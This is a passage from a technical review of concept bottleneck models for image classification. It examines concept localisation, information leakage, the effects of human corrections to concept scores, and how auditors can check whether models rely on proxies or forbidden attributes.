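The model also learns a prototype for each concept, a vector representing how the concept usually appears in the network's features. CLIP's scores determine which prototypes each patch may help to train. Comparing the prototypes with the features at each position gives a target map for every concept, and a loss pushes the concept's influence map towards this target. The influence of position p on concept k is

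V_k(p) = Σ_d F_d(p) · (average of ∂score_k/∂F_d over all positions)

where F_d(p) is the network's d-th feature at that position.

This is essentially the formula for Grad-CAM, which the paper then uses to test localisation. People, not CLIP, made the annotations in the test, so a good result shows that the target maps were roughly right. But the test also measures the same map that the training shaped, so the deletion test, which blacks out the concept's region, is more independent. The table compares the model with two others that take their labels from automatic tools, on CUB and on a set of skin-disease photographs.

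| Measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted area contains the part, birds | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| Highlighted area contains the lesion, skin | 86.6% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| Score remaining after deletion, birds | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| Score remaining after deletion, skin | 80.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| Label accuracy, birds | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
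| Label accuracy, skin | 47.7% | 51.7% | 50.2% |

Removing the evidence lowered the locality-aware model's scores the most on both datasets. On the skin photographs, the label-free CBM had slightly better maps by the first measure but depended much less on the lesion, so the maps would have been a poor guide to how much each model relied on it. The locality-aware model lost little accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers, which reached 78.3% on the birds and 52.7% on the skin photographs.

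On the birds, however, the average concept score kept 79% of its value after the part it refers to was blacked out. As with the covered tails in the earlier masking tests, the predictor may be legitimately inferring the hidden part, or it may fail to use the part even when it is visible. The test also didn't black out some other region for comparison, so the black box itself may have caused part of the drop.

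The loss does not rule out the second explanation, because it controls only which position in the last layer a concept score comes from. A network can satisfy the loss by carrying information about the head to the tail's position. The small-patch networks in the CUB audit cannot do this, but they predicted concepts less accurately.

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the maps part of the calculation. The model computes a map for each concept from the image features, then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. Besides the usual losses for labels and concepts, one loss favours sparse maps. Training needs concept labels but no outlines.

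Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with outlines of 18 attributes. The test is fair because the outlines were not used in training. On the standard measure of overlap between the concept maps and the outlines (IoU), SL-CBM scored 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of an earlier model, CSS. SL-CBM did better, at 44.6% against 39.3%, on a measure that divides the shared area by the area of the map alone. A tiny map anywhere inside the outline scores 100% on that measure, so it favours the sparse maps that the training encourages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SL-CBM surpasses the other models in locality, but the IoU results do not support this.

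SL-CBM was at least as accurate as the other concept models. On RIVAL-10 it got 90.2% of concepts and 99.1% of classes right, compared with 85.7% and 98.7% for CSS. On CUB it identified the species correctly in 60.9% of images, compared with 58.9% for a post-hoc CBM built on the same small network. Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with an ordinary classifier, so the bottleneck's effect on accuracy is unknown.

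It was also the only one of the three models on CUB whose species predictions improved when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values. They take this as a sign that it had learned the concepts more faithfully. But correcting the scores could also improve predictions if the scores tracked the species. The model's design allows such scores, because information can reach a concept score through the summary of the whole image without appearing in the concept's map.

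### Concepts tied to example images

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give each concept a set of pictures that people can check. Their model first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, nose and lips in a photograph of a face. It compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, each of which has a picture and a list of concepts. The probability of a concept in a part is

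p(concept | part) = Σⱼ q(j | part) · πⱼ

where q(j | part) is the probability that the part matches prototype j, and πⱼ is the probability of the concept for that prototype. Suppose a patch of hair matches a prototype of grey hair with a probability of 0.9 and one of blond hair with a probability of 0.1, and these have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05 for "grey hair". The result is 0.887, which the model rounds to "present" before predicting the label.

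Halfway through training, the model replaces every prototype with the closest real image part from the training data. It also recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector cannot contain information that the picture lacks. A table of pictures and concepts then shows what the model treats as an example of each concept.

Because the model blacks out everything outside a part before comparing it with the prototypes, Colamonaco and colleagues can guarantee that the hidden pixels did not contribute to that part's concept predictions. This is a much stronger constraint than a loss on maps, since it holds for every image. (The segmentation network that chooses the parts does see the whole image, so the outline of a part could still carry some outside information.)

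They also tested whether people could repair the model by editing the table, which an ordinary CBM does not have. In pairs of coloured digits, they relabelled 30% of the threes as ones and 30% of the fours as eights, which gave some prototypes the wrong concepts. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

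The experiment shows that the table exposes labelling errors, which are easy to see when a picture of a three has the label "one". The table is less informative about proxies. In the earlier example of red bellies that are always spotted, the prototype's picture would show both features, and nobody could tell which one the match depends on. Colamonaco and colleagues also used the CLEVR-Hans scenes, but with noisy concept labels, so they did not test whether the table would reveal the problem with the grey cube.

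Accuracy was similar to an ordinary CBM's on the digits and CUB. On celebrity faces, balanced concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5% and label accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%.

The result on CUB is little evidence about grounding, however. The model treated the whole photograph as one part, so the guarantee about hidden pixels excluded nothing. It also used features from a network already trained to predict species and concepts, so its prototypes were sets of features instead of bird parts. It had 350 prototypes for 200 species, enough that a model could look up each species' concepts.

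In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show people how a concept changes an image, rather than showing them examples of the concept. Their model predicts concepts from the internal code of an image generator. They change the code in the direction that raises a concept's score, then generate a new image to see what the score responds to. Concept F1 was 63% on skin photographs and 39% on chest x-rays, similar to other concept models, and training needed no location labels.

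This method could reveal proxies directly. If a score for "enlarged heart" depended on a hospital tag, the tag should appear. But the evidence that the method finds the right regions consists of example images. Large changes to the code also alter correlated features, so to obtain precise maps, Fang and colleagues keep only the regions that change early and consistently. This filter could remove the signs of a proxy that an auditor would want to see.

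### When better labels are enough

Constraints on evidence work poorly if the labels are wrong. Suppose a branch hides a bird's tail, but the class-level label still marks "white tail" as present. A predictor can match this label reliably by using the head, but can only guess if it uses the tail region alone. With such labels, penalizing use of the head lowers concept accuracy even if the model gets better at detecting visible tails. Labels for each photograph remove this conflict. In the CUB audit, using them shifted much of the evidence from the head to the body and wings without any change to the network, and example images from Saralajew and colleagues show the same shift for "bill shape" and "wing colour".

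Even with better labels, the network still rarely found small parts such as tails. For these parts, it makes sense to restrict the predictor's input to a crop of the part or to small patches. The restriction should differ between concepts, since a crop of the tail doesn't show whether the bird is large.

Concepts that always appear together, like the spheres and toruses, cannot be separated using presence labels alone, but a mask or crop for each shape can separate them. Masks do not help if every large cube is grey. The developer then needs cubes in other colours, either in the training set or in another dataset used to train the concept predictor, as Stammer and colleagues had. When a few images break a correlation, giving them more weight can help. A developer who can find no such images may have to drop the concept and retrain.

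Other faults lie in how the model passes information on. More accurate concept labels cannot fix a bypass; the design must change so that the final prediction depends only on the displayed scores. Private codes may need only more weight on the concept labels during training, or training with several label predictors.

Even when images that break a correlation are too scarce for training, a developer can often find or make enough of them to test a predictor. Suppose a predictor for "white tail" is right on 50 of 100 photographs in which the bird's tail is not typical of its species. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish this predictor from one that is right on 90% of such photographs.

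## Do human corrections still work when a concept score rests on a proxy?

The main practical advantage of a CBM over an ordinary classifier is that people can correct its concept scores. A correction replaces the concept predictor's output, so its effect on the predicted label depends mostly on the label predictor. Corrections can therefore succeed even when the original scores came from proxies, although researchers often treat successful corrections as evidence that the model has learned its concepts.

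### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the knee x-rays, they corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting the first two lowered the error in the predicted severity grade (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, which suggests that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though Koh and colleagues add that showing this would take careful studies with people.

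On the bird photographs, they corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, perhaps because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

Concept accuracy did not predict how much corrections would help. On the x-rays, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections but the best after all ten, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with a low weight on the concept labels (0.01 instead of 1) got slightly worse when true values replaced its scores. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer instead of a small neural network. In independent and sequential models, this change left the concept predictor unchanged,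 so the difference did not come from concept accuracy, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

They describe the bird results as optimistic. Their simulated expert never makes a mistake and always gives the class-level value. They correct a concept only if the annotator marked it as visible, so the expert never reports on a hidden tail. But if a visible tail is unusual for the species, the expert still reports the usual one. Each correction therefore gives the model some information about the species. Since the 112 class-level values identify nearly every species, correcting all of them nearly tells the model the species.

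### What a correction tests

Suppose someone corrects a set S of concepts in an ordinary CBM. The label predictor then receives

ĉⱼ = cⱼ if concept j is in S, and ĉⱼ = gⱼ(x) otherwise

If S contains every concept, the prediction is f(c), which does not depend on the concept predictor g. Replacing the trained g with a random number generator would therefore give the same accuracy after full correction. In joint training, g influences what f learns, so the result may show what kind of scores f came to expect, but it does not show which part of the image those scores came from.

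When a person corrects only some concepts, the concept predictor g supplies the remaining scores, so its accuracy matters, but the evidence it uses need not. Suppose g identifies the species and looks up that species' concepts, and it mistakes a crow for a raven. Replacing some of the raven's concept values with the crow's class-level values moves the scores towards the crow and improves the label prediction. Corrections would help in the same way if g detected each feature but misjudged a few. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if its score for a tail concept hardly changes when someone covers the tail, as in the masking tests on CUB.

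The difference appears when a person reports what is in the photograph. Suppose a model predicts whether a bird belongs to a certain species from a single score s for "wing bar", a pale stripe across the wing. The label predictor computes 4s − 2 and applies a sigmoid to get a probability. Adults of the species have the bar and young birds don't, but the score tracks the species rather than the bar. The model then receives a photograph of a young bird of this species.

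| Source of the wing-bar score | Score | 4s − 2 | Probability of the right species |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| A person who looks at the wing | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| A simulated expert who uses the species' usual value | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The person is right about the wing, but the correction changes a correct label to a wrong one. The usual benchmark would not detect this, because its simulated expert would set the score to 1 and the result would be recorded as a small improvement.

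A predictor that really detected wing bars would also have failed on this bird. It would have given a score near 0 and a probability near 0.12 from the start, because the rule "wing bar, so this species" does not work for young birds. But the person would then have seen a wrong label next to a correct concept score, which at least points to the faulty rule. With the proxy, the score carried good evidence about the species but was labelled "wing bar", so the person removed that evidence by correctly marking the wing bar as absent.

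Real models have many concepts, so one correction usually does less damage. Suppose that five scores all track the species, each is 0.95, and the label predictor computes 0.8 times their sum, minus 2. The probability is again 0.86. If the young bird lacks all five features, correcting one score lowers the probability to 0.74, correcting two lowers it to 0.57, and correcting three lowers it to 0.38. The model now predicts the wrong species, so a person who checks more concepts can get a worse result.

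### Why a poor result is more informative than a good one

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how badly a label predictor handles true concept values. They correct every concept and compare the resulting label accuracy with that of a label predictor of the same kind trained on true values. The shortfall is

S_int = accuracy when trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's own label predictor on true concepts

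The models were chosen in pairs with nearly identical scores on the usual measures. All the data is synthetic. λ is the weight on the concept labels. A logit model passes its concept scores to the label predictor before applying the sigmoid.

| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, no corrections | Shortfall after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers, ordinary CBM, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
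| Table of numbers, logit CBM, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| 2D shapes, logit CBM, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| 2D shapes, logit CBM, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes, ordinary CBM, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes, ordinary CBM, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model predicted essentially every concept and label correctly, yet replacing its concept scores with the true values cut its label accuracy to about 33%. Almost all the scores were already on the right side of 0.5, so the corrections only moved them to exactly 0 or 1. The label predictor must have been relying on differences between scores such as 0.7 and 0.9, and those differences vanished when both became 1.

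Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor performance after corrections always indicates leakage, but that this test often misses leakage. A label predictor can use extra information in the scores and still respond sensibly to scores without it. Accuracy is also too coarse to detect small amounts of leakage.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) may perform well after corrections partly because of leakage. A correction selects either the "present" or the "absent" vector for a concept. Because training includes random corrections, the model can predict the label better by putting more information about it into the vector for the correct answer. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and on the table of numbers, but not on three other datasets. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why CEMs respond well to corrections. If so, a person who correctly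 selects "wing bar present" helps the model partly by giving it the vector that contains more information about the species.

"Perfect specificity" is too strong a claim for partial corrections. If someone raises the score for "large" but leaves "medium-sized" high, the label predictor receives a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. It can then fail even if no score contains anything beyond its concept. The claim is safer for full correction, where the shortfall also takes into account label predictors that are too simple for the task.

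To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues compare how much each score reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals:

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, average CTL correlated with the shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful warning sign.

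Neither measure would detect a proxy that matches its concept label throughout the data, because such a proxy involves no leakage. The result also depends on which labels are treated as correct. A wing-bar score that always equals the species' usual value has no leakage when measured against class-level labels, but it does leak when measured against what each photograph shows, because it reveals the species of young birds that have no bar.

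### How much one score can hold

As the handwritten digits example showed, even a single number can encode information beyond its concept. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace this to the training objective, which rewards a representation zⱼ for predicting concept j but does not penalise it for containing other information. At the extreme, zⱼ could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

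For example, a model could number the 200 species and, whenever a concept is present, output 0.9 plus the species number divided by 10,000. The scores would run from 0.9001 to 0.9200. They all round to 1, so concept accuracy would be perfect, yet each score would identify the exact species.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third term to the training loss. It asks how well one could predict zⱼ from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each zⱼ, and the extra term then amounts to a penalty on the squared distance from the target:

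γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ(x) − tⱼ)², where tⱼ = +3 or −3

If the penalty were zero, every image with a wing bar would have the same average value, which would reveal only that the image has a wing bar. The noise makes it hard to read small differences that encode other information. Corrections also become simpler, because the label predictor has already been trained on values around +3 and −3. By contrast, Koh and colleagues had to choose replacement values for their sequential and joint bird models, and used the 5th or 95th percentile of each concept's training scores.

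Almudévar and colleagues tested this by withholding some known properties of the images. They measured how much the representations reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond the reduction from the true concepts alone. In MPI3D, a set of images built from known factors, the task was to name an object's shape, and they withheld its horizontal position. On CUB, they withheld about half of the attribute groups.

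| Model | Leaked information, MPI3D | Shape accuracy, MPI3D | Leaked information, CUB | Concept accuracy, CUB | Species accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 96.3% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 96.1% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |

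On MPI3D, every concept model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The ordinary CBM classified almost every shape correctly, but the strictest minimal model classified only a quarter correctly. Nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy on shapes therefore depended on information that its concepts did not contain. On CUB, the differences in leaked information are small compared with the variation between results, so the benefit of the minimal models is less certain.

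Ordinary CBMs also kept information irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected many concepts, the error of ordinary CBMs sometimes increased. Minimal models with a low or medium γ responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On an animal dataset where all the models leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all of them.

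The constraint limits what a score contains, given the concept label, but not how the predictor computes it. With class-level labels, a predictor that recognised the species and output exactly +3 or −3 according to the species' usual concepts would receive no penalty. It would also give the young bird without a wing bar a score of +3, and a person who corrected that score would do the same damage as before.

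### The case for benign leakage

Removing leakage has a cost when the concept set is incomplete, as the MPI3D results show. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and that a model can use it without losing its response to corrections. The argument divides the representation of each concept into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

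- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes contributes as much about the label as the true concept would, so this information is not duplicated elsewhere.

Here I(A; B | D) is the information that A and B share once D is known, and the subscript −i means "all except the i-th".

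To encourage these conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training. This is the ordinary label loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value. If corrections leave the residual intact and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fixes the first term, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is the quantity sufficiency requires. The loss does not enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation emerges anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and the simplest is to keep information about a concept where the corrections go.

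The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. An independently trained CBM, which has little leakage, reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unlabelled units, trained with the intervention loss, reached 73.3%. Their concept AUCs were nearly equal, at 93.9% and 93.7%. The hybrid model also improved more with corrections, although hybrid models of this size trained without the intervention loss had hardly responded to them.

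Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the label predictors used the concepts. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid model's five largest weights for a species were also among the independent model's top five. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.0 with the independent one. The hybrid model trained with the intervention loss therefore uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent model. The comparison does not measure what makes each concept score high or low.

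In an experiment that bears more directly on proxies, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 of an ordinary network's internal units to the 22 concepts. The network was trained with the label loss and the intervention loss but no concept loss, so nothing penalised a unit for disagreeing with its concept label. It still became more accurate as a simulated expert set more of these units to the true values of their concepts. Without these corrections, the units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%, well above chance but far below the 94% that the trained concept predictors achieved.

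Espinosa Zarlenga reasonably presents this as evidence that the intervention loss encourages localisation. It is also the clearest evidence that a model can respond well to corrections without a good concept predictor. The label predictor learned to use true concept values because it received them during training, regardless of what the units produced on their own.

The defence deliberately leaves shortcuts aside because it considers them a problem for all neural networks, not just concept models. Still, giving extra information its own units could help with proxies. In the wing-bar example, one number had to both describe the bar and carry the evidence about the species. If other units carried that evidence, the score could describe the bar alone, and setting it to 0 might not make a correct species prediction wrong. But this division has to be supported by the labels. With class-level labels,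 training would still reward a wing-bar score that followed the species.

### Harm on the way to a full correction

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the two conditions alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, partly refines that position. It proves that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency while a true correction still does arbitrarily large harm.

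Their proof uses a small example in which the quantity to predict is Y = C + 10U. C is a labelled concept, U is an unlabelled factor, and the two are independent coin flips with values 0 or 1. The model's extra unit stores whether U equals the *predicted* value of C, rather than U itself. The label predictor computes U from that unit and the predicted value of C.

When C = 1 and U = 0, the correct label is Y = 1. Suppose the concept predictor wrongly outputs 0. Since U is also 0, the extra unit records "same", and the label predictor computes U as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the extra unit still records "same", so the label predictor computes U as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10.

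If the concept predictor is wrong 1% of the time, correcting it raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the extra unit holds about 92% of the information about Y that the concept lacks, so the model nearly satisfies sufficiency.

The harm can grow without limit only because the factor of 10 can be replaced by any number. If the factor is fixed, the harm shrinks as concept errors become rarer. The theorem proves that the two conditions are not enough, but it does not show that networks learn such an awkward code, and the intervention loss would penalise this one heavily.

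The intervention loss is measured only after every concept is correct, but a person with hundreds of concepts to check will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts, which differed in how well the concepts identified the species, and trained hybrid models, each with 32 extra units, on features from CLIP. For each model, they simulated corrections in 512 random orders, using the annotations of the individual photographs. They counted an order as harmful if, at any stage before the last, the average loss on the test photographs was higher than with no corrections.

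Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful stage.

That percentage overstates the harm, because any increase in loss above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. The largest increase found for each model at a partial stage was 0.0054 on average. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 corresponds to a fall in that probability from, for example, 0.700 to 0.696. An average can hide larger increases on a few photographs if the loss falls slightly on the rest, but the effect on a typical photograph is negligible.

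The benefit of corrections was just as small. Even with the intervention loss, 50 corrections based on what an annotator recorded in the photograph raised species accuracy by only 0.0019. In the 2020 experiments, corrections with class-level values improved it substantially. This comparison doesn't prove that the labels caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways and the individual annotations contain mistakes. But we would expect such a difference if much of the benefit in the usual benchmark came from information about the species in the corrections.

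To reduce harm at partial stages, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. In training, they pick a random set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i, and penalise any increase in the label loss ℓ when concept i is corrected too:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S))

Adding this loss to the intervention loss cut the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average largest increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The concept scores were slightly less accurate than in the model without either loss.

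Corrections did more harm when the concept set left more about the species unexplained. Verghese and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data, where they could control how much the label depended on unlabelled concepts. The pattern held both for full correction and for the share of correction orders that were harmful. Without either loss, 84% of correction orders in the synthetic data were harmful.

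The monotonic loss trains only the label predictor and the extra units. It cannot change the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by distorting them. The loss can make corrections safer, but it leaves a proxy in place. If the training data included young birds with accurate labels for each photograph, the loss would discourage the label predictor from switching away from the correct species when someone reports that the wing bar is missing. With class-level labels, that case would never occur in training.

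### When the images change

Corrections should be most valuable on unfamiliar images, where a model makes more mistakes. An expert may still be able to read a noisy x-ray that confuses the model. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random black and white specks to test images and then correcting concepts.

Ordinary CBMs were equally accurate on clean and noisy images once every concept was corrected, as the correction formula implies, because full correction replaces everything that came from the image. CEMs remained much less accurate on noisy images even after full correction, because a correction selects a vector that the model has computed from the noisy image. The noise therefore gets past the correction by the same route that gave the CEM a large bypass gap in the CUB audit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this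 leakage poisoning.

They compare each model with a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. A model that does worse than this classifier would do better if it ignored the image. CEMs and most other models with a bypass often did worse than the classifier on noisy images.

Their alternative, MixCEM, builds each concept vector from a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part that depends on the image:

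vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · image-specific part

H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept score p, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 1 when p is 0.5. A score of 0.99 keeps about 92% of the image-specific part, and a score of 0.5 removes it. The idea is that noisy images produce less certain scores, so the model relies less on their image-specific parts. Training also rewards the model for predicting the correct label from the fixed parts alone, and it sometimes drops the image-specific parts at random.

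On clean CUB images with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and the CEM were both about 74% accurate. With specks on 5% of the pixels and no corrections, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. Corrections then helped MixCEM much more than the CEM. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's. MixCEM usually matched or beat the classifier that received only the corrected concepts, except on one dataset and briefly on another, both of which had unreliable concept labels.

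Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested MixCEM on TravelingBirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. With an incomplete concept set and every concept corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than an earlier CEM variant designed to respond well to corrections. With the complete set and no corrections, a probabilistic CBM did better than MixCEM. That model also uses fixed concept vectors, and they suspect these vectors limit how much the background can influence the predicted label.

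On noisy images, MixCEM does not always regain the accuracy it has on clean ones, and people cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognizable. MixCEM also relies on uncertainty to detect problems, but a model that uses a proxy can be confident and wrong. A score of 0.95 for the missing wing bar has an uncertainty of only 0.29, so MixCEM would keep 71% of the image-specific part. Correcting the score to 0 would switch to the vector for "absent" but would still keep 71%, because the model calculates that share from its own prediction.

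## What can an auditor or overseer conclude from concept scores?

People who use a CBM will probably read its concept scores more often than they correct them. An overseer, such as a radiologist who approves a model's recommendations, reads the scores one case at a time. An auditor, who often works outside the organisation that runs the model, examines many cases to judge whether the model is fit for its use. Both rely on explanations of the form "the model chose this label because these concepts are present". Such an explanation has two links, one from the concept scores to the label and one from the input to the concept scores.

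If the label predictor f is linear and nothing bypasses the scores, an auditor can check by hand how the scores produce the label. But the concept predictor g is a deep network, as opaque as any other image classifier, so the auditor can't check how it produces the scores from the input in the same way.

### One decision, sentence by sentence

Suppose a CBM advises whether to refer a patient with knee pain to a surgeon. Its scores for one x-ray are 0.9 for "bone spur", 0.8 for "narrowed joint space" and 0.2 for "hardened bone" (invented values). The label predictor computes

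2.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 2.0 = 1.1

and a sigmoid turns this into a 75% probability of referral. An explanation of this decision might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "The bone spur score added 1.8, more than any other score." | The formula for f |
| "With a bone spur score of 0, the probability would have been 33%." | The formula for f |
| "The x-ray shows a bone spur." | A look at the x-ray, or g's accuracy on similar x-rays |
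| "The high score came from the bone spur." | Tests of g |
| "Without the bone spur, the model would not have advised referral." | The formula for f and tests of g |

The last sentence resembles the second but makes a stronger claim. The formula gives the effect of changing a score, which may differ from the effect of changing the knee. If g's spur score depends on the general look of an arthritic joint, it might stay at 0.9 on an x-ray of the same knee without the spur. Or all three scores might fall, which would put the probability below 33%.

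Even the exact sentences depend on a comparison. The figure of 1.8 is relative to a bone spur score of 0. Suppose the clinic's average patient scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three concepts. Relative to that patient, the spur score added only 0.2, while the joint space score added 0.75. A doctor who wants to know why this patient's prediction differs from the average patient's needs the comparison with the average patient.

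If f is a small neural network, its weights no longer give each score a fixed contribution, but an auditor can still change a score and recompute the label. If the model has a bypass, even this test can't fully explain the label, because the label can change while the scores stay the same, as often happened with the CEM in the CUB audit.

### Why did the model decide this case as it did?

An overseer can compare each score with the image. A mismatch is informative, since either the score is wrong or the overseer has missed something. A match is weaker evidence, because a score based on a proxy usually matches the image too.

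The reliability of a concept score depends on the patient. Suppose the bone spur predictor is 95% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on x-rays that show a spur with a normal joint space, or a narrowed joint space with no spur. The 55% figure applies to a patient with either of these unusual combinations. An auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately on examples where concepts don't follow their usual correlation, and give the result to the overseer.

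A second test is to cover the evidence for a concept, but the conclusion depends on the choice of control masks. Saralajew and colleagues ran a blurring test on their small-patch network. Blurring a random area had less than a fifth of the effect of blurring the named part, but blurring an unrelated part of the bird had almost two-thirds of it. With only the random control, the scores would have seemed to depend almost entirely on the named part.

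Several high scores may come from a single cause, such as a long feature vector. Saralajew and colleagues found that, in an ordinary CBM, the lengths of the feature and weight vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in concept scores, and the angle between them for 0.3%. An overseer who sees five high scores should therefore not count them as five separate findings.

### Does the model use a forbidden attribute?

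An employer may want to know whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model uses the tag on an x-ray. An auditor cannot conclude that the model ignores such an attribute just because it is missing from the list of concepts or has a weight of zero.

Suppose a CBM screens recorded job interviews. Its concept "female" has a weight of zero, and it bases its decision on 4s − 2.4, where s is the score for "speaks clearly". Two applicants speak equally clearly, but g gives the man 0.7 and the woman 0.5. The sigmoid turns the resulting values, 0.4 and −0.4, into probabilities of 60% and 40%. The model treats the applicants differently because of sex, although the weight on "female" is zero.

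More generally, let a be the forbidden attribute (0 or 1), and suppose that it shifts the score for concept j by δⱼ from the true value cⱼ. The label predictor then computes, apart from a constant,

Σⱼ wⱼ(cⱼ + δⱼa) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + a · Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ

The attribute has an effect through these shifts unless the last sum is zero. An auditor can read the weights wⱼ from f, but the shifts δⱼ come from g. Deleting the concept "female" would not change any of the other shifts.

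The attribute can also reach the label through a bypass, or through concepts that g detects correctly. If the model gives weight to "wears a tie", men will score higher on average even if g detects ties perfectly. Whether this counts as using sex is a legal or policy question that testing g cannot answer.

An auditor can train a probe to predict the attribute from the concept scores. Success shows that the information is available to f, though f may not use it. Failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might succeed, and it doesn't show whether there is a bypass. To check for one, the auditor also needs the bypass gap and a probe on any hidden units or vectors that feed the label predictor. The most direct test is to edit only the attribute in the input and record how the label and each score change. When such edits are impractical, the auditor can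 compare people who have the same true concept values but differ in the attribute.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Someone who finds an unwanted concept in a model may want to delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, show why this often fails. The remaining concepts may carry the same information, and the model may have relied on the deleted concept so heavily that it performs badly without it. Their method, CBDebug, asks a person to mark the concepts that should not matter, then retrains the model in three steps:

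1. Label: the model scores every training image on the marked concepts. These scores serve as estimates of how strongly the unwanted cue is present.
2. Reweight: a classifier learns to distinguish the real pairs of cue scores and class labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If it gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets a weight of η / (1 − η).
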